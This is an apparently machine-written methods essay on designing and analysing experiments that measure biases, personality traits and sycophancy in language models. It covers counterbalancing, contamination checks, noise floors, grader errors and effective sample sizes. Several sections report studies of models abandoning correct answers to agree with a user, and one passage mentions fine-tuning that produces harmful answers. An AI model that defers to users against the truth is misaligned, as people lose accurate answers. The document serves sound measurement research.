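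Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire, does not detect this problem. It measures how consistent the answers to different items are, and researchers often treat a value above 0.8 as a sign that the items measure one trait. But a model that tends to agree with everything will also produce a high alpha if every item points the same way. On the questionnaires and tasks with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced ones, alpha fell to around zero and was sometimes negative. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

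A researcher's choice of items can therefore create a profile, even unintentionally. The model in the example above scores 4.0 for anxiety on the forward statements alone. On the reverse statements alone it scores 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, on the calm side of the midpoint. The gap between the forward-only and reverse-only scores is always twice the response bias.

Choice tasks were at least as vulnerable to these habits as self-description questionnaires. If the risky lottery is always option B, a habit of choosing B can be mistaken for a taste for risk. Meyer and colleagues found more instability on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire. Reversing the rating scale for every item did not help, because all the items still ran in the same direction. Reversing it for only half of the items might help, but they did not test this.

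The cause of the bias is unclear. People often show acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in humans. Acquiescence cannot fully explain the bias in the 56 models, because some leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement.

Balancing the items also does not remove the pull toward socially desirable answers. A model biased toward answers that sound calm would reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", just as a calm respondent would, and the formulas would count this bias as a trait.

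### What remains after removing response bias

It would be wrong to conclude that models differ only in their response habits. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences in how models judge particular things. They asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing, concrete or masculine a word is. With five repetitions, this gave 74.9 million ratings. They divided each rating into five parts:

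rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what the models agree on, and the "model" part is one model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The "model × word" part is idiosyncrasy, or a model's unusual rating of a particular word. If most models rate "thunder" 6 for arousal and "whisper" 2, a model that answers 7 and 3 rates everything a point higher. A model that answers 5 and 3 has the same average as the others but rates "thunder" lower and "whisper" higher. The repetitions let us tell such differences from noise.

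Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. In data simulated without idiosyncrasy, the same analysis gave estimates of at most 0.033%, so noise cannot explain the result.

Some of this idiosyncrasy could still be a response habit. A model that avoids the ends of the scale would also answer 5 and 3 in the example, and the analysis would count that as an unusual judgment of both words. The simulated data can't rule this out because they included no such habit. A second test makes it unlikely that the habit explains all of the idiosyncrasy. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's unusual judgments on one scale from its judgments on the other 13. These predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions from other models' judgments. If models differed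 only in how widely they spread their answers, another model's judgments should have worked about as well.

This result is compatible with the 81% to 90% from the personality questionnaire because the two studies measured different things. A questionnaire averages many answers into one trait score, which largely cancels out unusual judgments of single items. There is good evidence that models judge particular words in stable, individual ways, but this does not show that one model is more anxious or adventurous than another.

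### Separating order, label and content

Asking each question in both orders cancels both position and label habits but does not show which of them a model has. If A always comes first, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. Brucks and Toubia, in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found separate order and label effects in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from long lists favoured the early options even when the researchers reversed the index numbers, so the order mattered more than the number.

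*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested how Google's Gemma 4-e4b handles two documents that contradict each other. For example, an older official guideline might recommend the project-management method Agile, while a newer team update recommends Waterfall. The model's choice could depend on the source, the order or a general preference for one of the words. The paper used four versions of each prompt, which are enough to separate these effects.

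Fitch measured *e*, the log-odds of answering "Waterfall" instead of "Agile". The last column below shows an invented model that favours the word "Waterfall" by 0.8, the newer source by 1.0, and whichever word comes first by 0.3.

| Prompt | First document | Second document | Log-odds of "Waterfall" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e*₁ | Older: Agile | Newer: Waterfall | 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.5 |
| *e*₂ | Newer: Waterfall | Older: Agile | 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.1 |
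| *e*₃ | Older: Waterfall | Newer: Agile | 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.1 |
| *e*₄ | Newer: Agile | Older: Waterfall | 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.5 |

Four sums recover the separate effects:

word preference = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄)/4 = 0.8

source effect = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄)/4 = 1.0

position effect = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄)/4 = −0.3

null check = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ + *e*₃ − *e*₄)/4 = 0

An experimenter who only swapped the order of the documents would measure only *e*₁ and *e*₂. Their average is 1.8, which overstates the source effect because 0.8 of it comes from the word preference. In Fitch's pilot data, such preferences produced an artificial swing of 1.58.

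The null check compares prompts that put the older document first with prompts that put the newer one first. This order alone should not make the model favour the word Waterfall, so the result should be close to zero. A result clearly different from zero means that the effects do not simply add up or that the prompts differ in some unintended way.

The same design works for a two-option question in a bias experiment. Four prompts present the biased option first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B. The log-odds of choosing that option, averaged across the four prompts, measure the preference for its content. Comparing the prompts that label it A with those that label it B gives the label effect, and comparing the prompts that list it first with those that list it second gives the order effect. The null check compares prompts that list A before B with prompts that list B before A.

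Log-odds suit this calculation better than percentages. Suppose a model would choose the biased option 70% of the time without any position habit, and its habit is as strong as in the first example of this section. It will choose the option 84% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Averaging these percentages gives 67%, while averaging the log-odds gives the true 70%. If a model returns only text, the experimenter can estimate the percentages from repeated runs, but the log-odds are undefined when every run gives the same answer.

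In Fitch's cleanest condition, the source effect was 1.05 and the position effect was −0.27, which favours the first document. The source effect alone would raise a 50% chance to 74%, and the position effect alone would raise it to 57%. The null check gave 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.09.

However, this check was not fully independent, because Fitch had excluded word pairs that failed it badly, including one that failed in this condition. With that pair restored, the source effect still exceeded the position effect by about the same amount (0.81 instead of 0.77), so the main result holds for this model and these 13 or 14 word pairs.

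The null check failed in one of the ten conditions, which could easily be chance. A second check, on the roles of the documents, failed in five of eight, which is too many for chance. The largest stray effect was about 0.16, which is small compared with the source effect but as large as another of Fitch's main findings, a difference of 0.16 in how much an official-sounding header reduced the position effect. That finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

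The position effect ranged from −0.17 to −0.88 across the ten conditions, although the documents disagreed about the same thing in all of them. An experimenter therefore cannot measure a model's position habit with one wording and subtract it from results from another. Each wording needs its own counterbalanced set of prompts.

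## Choosing materials, control conditions and scoring

Many experimenters take their test questions straight from psychology, and the most famous ones are probably in a language model's training data. Textbooks and web pages that discuss the Linda problem usually give both the answer most people choose and an explanation of why it is wrong. A model trained on such pages could repeat the popular answer, which the experimenter may take as a sign that it judges by representativeness, or it could repeat the explanation and seem to reason well about probability. Neither response is good evidence of how the model handles an unfamiliar question of the same kind.

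An experimenter can check whether familiarity with the classic questions affects a model's answers by writing new questions with the same structure and comparing the error rates. If a model makes the error on 5% of the classic questions and 40% of the new ones, it probably does well on the classics because it recognises them. If it makes the error on 60% of the classics and 10% of the new questions, it has probably learned the error from the literature about it. If the rates are similar, familiarity probably matters little, as long as the new questions are about as hard as the old ones.

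### Detecting memorised questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four common questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits. The first baseline below is an average over the questionnaires, and the others are for five traits and a five-point scale.

| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | Baseline |
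| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce a statement from its number (similarity in meaning) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Fill in a statement's missing key word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | none established |
| Name the trait that a statement measures (accuracy score, F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Give the score for each answer option (mean error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Choose the answer that earns a target score (mean error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 |

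Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires are strongly contaminated, but the last three tasks do not require remembering the questionnaire. Someone who had never seen a personality test could tell that "is talkative" describes an extravert, and would agree with it if told to get a high score for extraversion.

The first task is a better test of memory. Its baseline is the similarity between a statement and a short definition of the trait it measures. A model could produce such a definition without knowing the statement. The average model did no better than this baseline, though ten of the 21 models scored above 0.32. There is good evidence that GPT-5 has memorised parts of these questionnaires, but much less evidence that a typical model has. Repeating the last four tasks with newly written statements would show how much of the models' success on them comes from understanding.

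### Paraphrased, new and generated items

Paraphrasing a famous question takes little effort, but a model may still recognise the characters and structure. Changing the names, setting and numbers as well makes recognition less likely.

Newly written items avoid memorised wording, but nobody yet knows how well they measure the trait. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) created new ambiguous pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences and gave them to models playing assigned characters. When the test's framing made some answers seem socially desirable, answers to classic questionnaires shifted in a consistent direction, while responses to the new materials showed little directional shift. However, the questionnaires recovered the characters' personality traits slightly better. The new materials also need a second model to interpret the replies, which adds another source of error.

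A program can generate any number of new questions with known answers and adjustable difficulty. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used a program to generate questions in which two counters change over many rounds and the model must say whether one of them has passed a threshold. Such questions are very narrow, so results may not carry over to other tasks. A user's contrary opinion strongly swayed GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash on short moral stories but barely moved them on the counter problems.

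### Prompts that differ in one thing

To show that some feature of a prompt causes a bias, an experimenter needs a matched prompt that differs only in that feature. This is difficult with templates because changing one feature often changes another.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because a user disagrees. SycEval reported that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer than after it. But a user who objects first has to name an answer, such as "I think the answer is C". In SycEval's milder objections to a finished answer, the user only said that the model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, in which the user objects after the model has answered and names a different answer.

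The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model's final answer matched the user's. The change in the original comparison is the sum of the two separate effects.

| Model and format | Original comparison | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
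| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.3 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written answers | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, written answers | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 |

The original comparison is positive in every row, so testing more models would have seemed to confirm the result. With naming held constant, objecting first made models give in less in three of the five rows, and the +5.7 in the last row is not statistically significant. SycEval's two stronger kinds of objection name an answer in both conditions, and for Llama the effect of naming nearly vanished with those objections, as expected if naming is the cause. These are small open models and SycEval tested proprietary ones, so the figures do not measure how much of SycEval's published gap comes from naming.

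Even a formatting instruction can affect the results. Gupta and colleagues took a request to answer with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, though slight differences in the wording of the request may have contributed to these changes. Experimenters should therefore keep such instructions in the same place in every condition.

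### Measuring the noise floor

A matched prompt still differs from the original in wording, and any change in wording can alter a model's answers. The noise floor is how much the answers change when an experimenter repeats a prompt or rewords it without changing its meaning. An effect no larger than the noise floor is weak evidence of bias.

In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) measured the floor for a stereotype test. Researchers often translate an English test and treat a lower score in the other language as a sign of less bias. Kumar gave ten open models 362 English items and machine translations of them into seven languages. The score compares the likelihoods a model assigns to stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations of a text, and 0.5 means no preference. The English average was 0.536, and all ten models scored lower in each of the other seven languages than in English.

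To find out how much of this drop could be noise, Kumar reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. A language model also rewrote 100 of them. The average score moved by about 0.008. Most of this came from having a limited number of items. If the changes in individual items average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* items will typically differ from zero by

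σ × √(2 / (π*n*))

With σ = 0.20 and 360 items, this is 0.008. With only 40 items, it would be 0.025, almost as large as the drop Kumar found for Korean.

Kumar then subtracted each item's English score from its translated score. Using these paired differences removes the large variation between items that would otherwise hide a small shift. Kumar used a sign-flip test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. If translation had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. A program can therefore flip the signs at random thousands of times and count how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If ten items all fall by the same amount, only 2 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns give an average that large, for a p-value of 0.002.

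| Language | Average drop from English | Models with a reliable drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 of 10 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 of 10 |
| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 of 10 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 of 10 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 of 10 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 of 10 |
| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 of 10 |

None of the 30 comparisons between English and machine-reworded English passed the same test. But a test that rarely gives false alarms may also miss real effects, so Kumar added shifts of known size to the reworded data. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70% and 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items. The Spanish result is therefore poor evidence that translation has no effect. The drops that did pass are probably overestimates, since a small real shift passes mainly when chance makes it look bigger.

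The models still had preferences in other languages, but these often differed from their preferences in English and partly cancelled out in the average. A model's score for an English item correlated at 0.48 with its score for the reworded item and at only 0.23 with its score for the translation. Even the reliable drops are therefore not evidence that the models are less biased in Hindi or Korean. If they were, the scores of individual items should be closer to 0.5, but their average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in most of the other languages. Hindi's was 0.08, but only because its longer sentences dilute the effect of a single word.

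A bias experiment needs several rewordings of each control prompt. The differences among these controls show how large a difference can arise without the bias, which gives a baseline for judging the difference between the biased prompt and its control. Adding shifts of known size to the control data then shows how small an effect the experiment could detect.

### Selecting on a first answer

Many studies of sycophancy start with questions that a model has answered correctly, challenge each answer and count how many become wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) both use this measure. Some of the answers counted as wrong would have changed even without a challenge.

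Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly each time it is asked, and its second answer does not depend on its first. It gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. If the experimenter asks those 800 again in neutral words, the model gets 160 wrong, so 20% of its initially correct answers change. If 25% change when a user objects, the objection accounts for only 5 percentage points. A researcher who never asked the neutral question would attribute all 25 points to the objection.

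A difference that small is also hard to measure. With 200 questions per condition, its standard error is about 4 points. An experiment would need about 1,100 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

In this example, wrong answers seem much easier to change than right ones because 80% of them become right on a neutral second try. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found more sycophantic switching when a model's original answer was wrong, and suggested that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. Random variation between answers could produce at least part of that difference.

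Accuracy alone does not determine how many answers will change. If *p* is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and the two answers are again independent, then

share of initially correct answers that change = 1 − (average of *p*²) / (average of *p*)

If *p* is 0.8 for every question, the share is 20%. If the model always gets the same half of the questions right and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right, its accuracy is still 80%, but the share is 15%. If it always gets the same 80% of the questions right and always fails the rest, the share is zero.

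Stricter selection helps. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. In the 15% example, requiring two correct answers instead of one would lower the share to about 11%.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not solve the problem, because the follow-up is a different prompt, and any extra text could change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Temperature 0 can also hide real sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that changes its answer in 20% of random draws may never do so at temperature 0, because keeping its answer is the most likely response. They drew 20 answers per question instead.

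### The same flaw in research on people

Psychologists encountered this problem in the free-choice experiment, which dates from 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The traditional explanation is that people justify their choice to themselves by changing what they like.

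Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the choice also shows which item the person probably preferred already. If someone rates two art prints equally and then picks the Monet, the first ratings probably put the Monet too low or the other print too high. A second round of ratings will tend to correct this error, even if the person's taste never changes. This is regression to the mean again, here because the items are grouped by whether the person chose them.

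Chen and Risen tested this on 80 people who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group and 1.75 in the second, where the choice came too late to cause the change. In a repeat with 100 people and higher stakes, the gains were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference just short of statistical significance.

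The same reasoning can change what counts as a chance result. In a study of four-year-olds, each child chose one sticker (A) over another (B), then chose between B and a third sticker (C), after rating all three equally. The children picked B over C 37% of the time, and the researchers compared this with 50%. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C only in the first. If all three orders are equally likely, children whose tastes never change will pick B about 33% of the time.

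In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof is incorrect, although part of it can be saved. The practical warning does not depend on the proof. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and the usual pattern appeared. The pattern was also stronger for hard choices than for easy ones, a difference that psychologists had taken as support for the traditional explanation.

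However, people do seem to change their preferences after a choice. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had removed the artifact and found a moderate effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.40). Researchers who find an artifact therefore have reason to measure the effect again with a proper control, because it may still appear.

### Asking again without pressure

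Huang and Zhang applied such a control to eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with and without one line of pressure from the user and kept everything else identical, including the request to answer again. By their count, none of 14 earlier studies had a fully matched control, and about half had a partial one.

Models tend to stick to what they have already written, so keeping the first answer in the conversation meant that fewer answers changed than if the models had answered afresh. The 20% in the earlier example is therefore closer to an upper limit than a typical value. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers to the longer counter problems without any pressure. When the user stated the opposite opinion, its rate of changed answers on the counter problems rose by a further 68 to 75 percentage points, so the pressure did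 change its answers.

The control also showed what happens when the first answer is unusual for the model. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each moral question and sometimes placed one of the model's minority answers in the conversation. A mild objection then raised the rate of change by 33 to 77 points in nine of the ten models analysed. They attribute most of this increase to the models returning to their usual answers. A study that records only one first answer cannot separate these returns from deference.

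A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. On the counter problems, a contrary opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, usually after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval because its overall sycophancy rate counts corrections as well as new errors.

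Another solution is to avoid selecting on a first answer. *Check My Work?* (2025) compared models' accuracy with and without a student's suggested answer. For GPT-4.1 nano, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by up to 14.7 points and a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. Random changes between answers affect all conditions equally, so they do not create a false effect.

### Checking the scoring by hand

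Scoring errors can hide a bias or create one, as they may have done with Kimi K2's below-chance scores. Kumar describes three that produce no warning. A program can read a dataset's labels backwards, identify the stereotyped answer by its position instead of its content, or skip the first token of a continuation. The last error is serious when two sentences differ only in beginning with "He" or "She". When Kumar put the two labelling errors back, the English average fell from 0.536 to 0.49, and none of the drops in other languages was reliable.

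Results worse than random guessing are a useful warning. In Han and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 405B had a mean error of 2.29 when it gave the scores for answer options, while random guessing gives 1.60 on a five-point scale and 1.94 on a six-point one. Reversing every score on a five-point scale would give a mean error of 2.4, so the model or the scoring program may have reversed some of the scales.

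Experimenters should read a random sample of replies from each condition and compare their own scores with the program's. If 50 replies contain no scoring errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Each condition needs its own sample because an error that is more common in one condition can look like an effect.

Refusals can create a false effect. Suppose a model picks the risky option in 40% of its answers however the problem is worded, but refuses to answer 20% of the time when the problem mentions deaths. If the program counts refusals as safe choices, the risky share in that condition falls to 32%, and the experimenter reports an 8-point framing effect. Dropping the refusals restores the 40%, but that figure is accurate only if the model would have answered the refused questions like the others. A cautious experimenter also calculates the result twice, counting every refusal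 first as safe and then as risky, which here gives a range from 32% to 52%. Huang and Zhang ran a similar check on unreadable replies, and their main results for fixed-format answers kept the same direction.

Truncation rates are also likely to differ between conditions, because pressure can make a model write more. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies with visible calculations rose from 15% in the control to between 70% and 91% under most of the polite objections. A tight length limit would cut off more of these replies and could stop the model from reaching a corrected answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction looked like a single tendency to change answers when models could not finish their reasoning. When models had enough room, the two effects were distinguishable and self-correction was larger.

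### Language models as graders

Many researchers have another language model grade free-text replies. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested whether typos affect these grades. They used 3,822 replies to questions such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. Four graders decided whether each reply pointed to one person, the other or neither. Ryu and colleagues then added typos to about 30% of the words and had the graders judge the replies again.

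| Grader | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Net rise in replies graded as biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 0.2 points |

For Llama, the typos shifted verdicts almost entirely toward "biased". If they had only made the graders less accurate, the verdicts should have shifted in both directions. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a grader has to understand the whole reply to judge it neutral, but can pick a person from one readable fragment. "Biased" means only that the grader thought the reply pointed to one of the two people, who may not have been the target of the stereotype. The researchers did not have people confirm that the misspelled replies kept their meaning.

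These errors could produce a false effect if spelling differs between conditions. For example, a model asked to play a teenager in one condition and a lawyer in the other may use more informal spelling as the teenager. With Llama as the grader, that alone could make the teenager seem several points more biased. GPT-5.4 was almost unaffected by typos, but the length or tone of a reply might still affect it.

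Grader errors also affect studies that count changed answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and never changes an answer, but the grader misjudges 5% of replies at random. About 6% of the answers first graded correct will then be graded wrong the second time. A neutral re-ask would produce the same 6%, so subtracting that rate also removes this error, as long as the grader is equally accurate in both conditions.

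Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The grader's kappa with the human majority was 0.70, while pairs of people averaged 0.63. This is reasonable evidence that the grader was about as reliable as a person overall. But the sample had only eight replies from each condition, too few to show whether the grader made more errors in one condition than in another.

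## Counting independent observations

When a language model answers the same question a thousand times, all the answers come from the same network. They show very precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but nothing about other prompts or other models. Answers from a thousand people show how widely a result holds, because people differ in knowledge, habits and upbringing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists treating repeated answers from one model like answers from different people among the common threats to research on models.

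Whether they count as a thousand observations depends on the claim.

| Claim about | Example | Unit of inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | This model picks the safe option in this scenario 70% of the time | One answer, given in a fresh conversation |
| A class of prompts | This model shows a framing effect in medical decisions | One scenario, with all its rewordings and repeats |
| One model | This model is prone to framing effects | One kind of task, such as medical or financial decisions |
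| Language models in general | Language models are prone to framing effects | One model, or one family of closely related models |

Rewordings of a scenario should be grouped with it because they tend to give similar results. If a story about a vaccine produces a strong framing effect, ten paraphrases of it probably will too.

Counting at too fine a level is called pseudoreplication. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) compares it to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives the experimenter 40 measurements but still only one participant.

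A study can have far fewer independent observations than data points. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a model on one kind of bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One part of the study collected 5,200 graded answers to only eight questions, so Nadaf counts eight observations. The true number may be even lower, since no version of the model gave a harmful answer to three of the questions. In one test, however, Nadaf counts 195 rows of data from 75 prompts as separate observations. Counted by row, the data rule out all but a small effect, but Nadaf acknowledges that they don't when counted by prompt.

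### The design effect

Suppose an experimenter collects *m* answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of *r*. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would be as informative as the actual sample. It equals the total number of answers divided by the design effect. With 50 prompts, 100 answers each and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 5,000 answers are as informative as about 99 independent ones.

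If the model makes the biased choice half the time overall, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for 5,000 answers, but the correct figure is 5.0 points. A result 5 points above chance is therefore only one standard error from chance, although the usual formula would make it look like overwhelming evidence.

For yes-or-no answers, *r* is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. In this example, *r* = 0.5 means that the model's chance of making the biased choice varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. At temperature 0, repeated answers are nearly identical, so *r* is close to 1 and the 5,000 answers count as about 50 independent observations.

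### Calculating the uncertainty

The simplest correct analysis is to average the answers to each prompt and treat the averages as the data. Suppose a model answers each of four prompts 25 times, and makes the biased choice in 100% of its answers to the first prompt, 80% to the second, 20% to the third and 0% to the fourth. The overall average is 50%. Treating the 100 answers as independent gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, while using the four averages gives 24.

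A clustered standard error reaches a similar result without averaging first. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every answer, adds up these differences within each prompt, squares the totals, and adds the squares:

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared prompt totals) / number of answers

If a prompt's answers all lean the same way, its differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. In the example it is 21 points, which is slightly too small because the basic formula underestimates uncertainty when there are few clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied clustering to a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

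A bootstrap over prompts estimates the uncertainty by resampling. A program draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each one together. It calculates the bias, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If several prompts paraphrase one question, the program should draw whole questions with all their paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

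Mixed models are useful when several language models answer the same prompts. The analyst treats both the prompts and the models as samples from larger populations (random effects) and estimates how much the results vary across each. A common mistake is to let only the baseline vary. Some scenarios attract more risky choices than others under any framing, but the framing effect may also be larger in some scenarios. An analyst who assumes the effect is the same everywhere is again treating repeated answers as independent evidence of it. Lin provides R code that lets the baseline vary and advises letting the effect vary too (random slopes) where the design calls for it. In Python, *evalci* (2026) offers clustered and paired analyses.

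An experimenter can check the analysis by splitting the prompts at random into two groups and comparing the groups as if they were two conditions. About 5% of such splits should give a significant difference. In the example with 50 prompts, a test that treats all 5,000 answers as independent would give a significant difference in about 78% of splits.

### What more answers, prompts and models buy

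With the same *r* of 0.5, new prompts soon become far more valuable than repeated answers.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 909 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 |

However many answers the experimenter collects, 50 prompts can never be worth more than 50/*r*, or 100, independent answers.

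Lowering the temperature cannot replace averaging repeated answers. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of a single score is 1/4 at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. Averaging repeated answers to each question at temperature 1 can reduce the variance toward 1/12, but at temperature 0 the repeats are identical, so the variance stays at 1/4.

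With several models, the variance of the average bias has four parts. If *M* models each give *m* answers to each of *P* prompts,

variance = *V*(models)/*M* + *V*(prompts)/*P* + *V*(models × prompts)/(*MP*) + *V*(repeats)/(*MPm*)

The third part arises because a prompt may affect one model more than another. Suppose the standard deviations of the four parts are 10, 15, 10 and 35 points. The first part does not apply to a claim about only the models tested.

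| Design | Standard error, tested models only | Standard error, language models in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 models, 50 prompts, 20 answers each | 2.27 | 5.01 |
| Twice the answers | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| Twice the prompts | 1.60 | 4.75 |
| Twice the models | 2.20 | 3.85 |

Adding new prompts helps most when the claim is about the tested models, and adding new models helps most when the claim is about language models in general. Doubling the number of answers each model gives to each prompt adds almost nothing in either case.

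In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied a similar formula to real tests. On MMLU, most of the variance came from the questions, so asking each one three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added new questions first. In a safety test scored by three language models, 73% of the variance came from the graders. Using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A small pilot study can show which source of variance is largest before the experimenter pays for the full study.

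Messing also found that collecting more data can make an incomplete analysis more misleading. If an experimenter uses a single wording and a single grader, adding questions narrows the reported interval but doesn't reduce the error from that wording and grader, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the right value.

### Models as subjects

Testing ten models gives fewer independent observations than testing ten people, because models share training data, methods and sometimes parts of their networks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

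Some of this agreement would arise even between unrelated models, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Company names don't reliably show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at about 0.65 between pairs of models by robust measures, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

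Shared errors limit what agreement between models can prove. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as graders had an average error correlation of 0.39. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Similarly, ten models that all show a bias on one badly written scenario do not provide ten independent confirmations of the bias.

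Similarity within model families is especially harmful to correlations across models. Suppose a researcher tests three model sizes from each of four companies and finds that weaker models are more biased. With 12 independent models, a correlation stronger than 0.58 is statistically significant at the 5% level. But if the three models from each company behave almost identically, there are effectively only four data points, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong 42% of the time.

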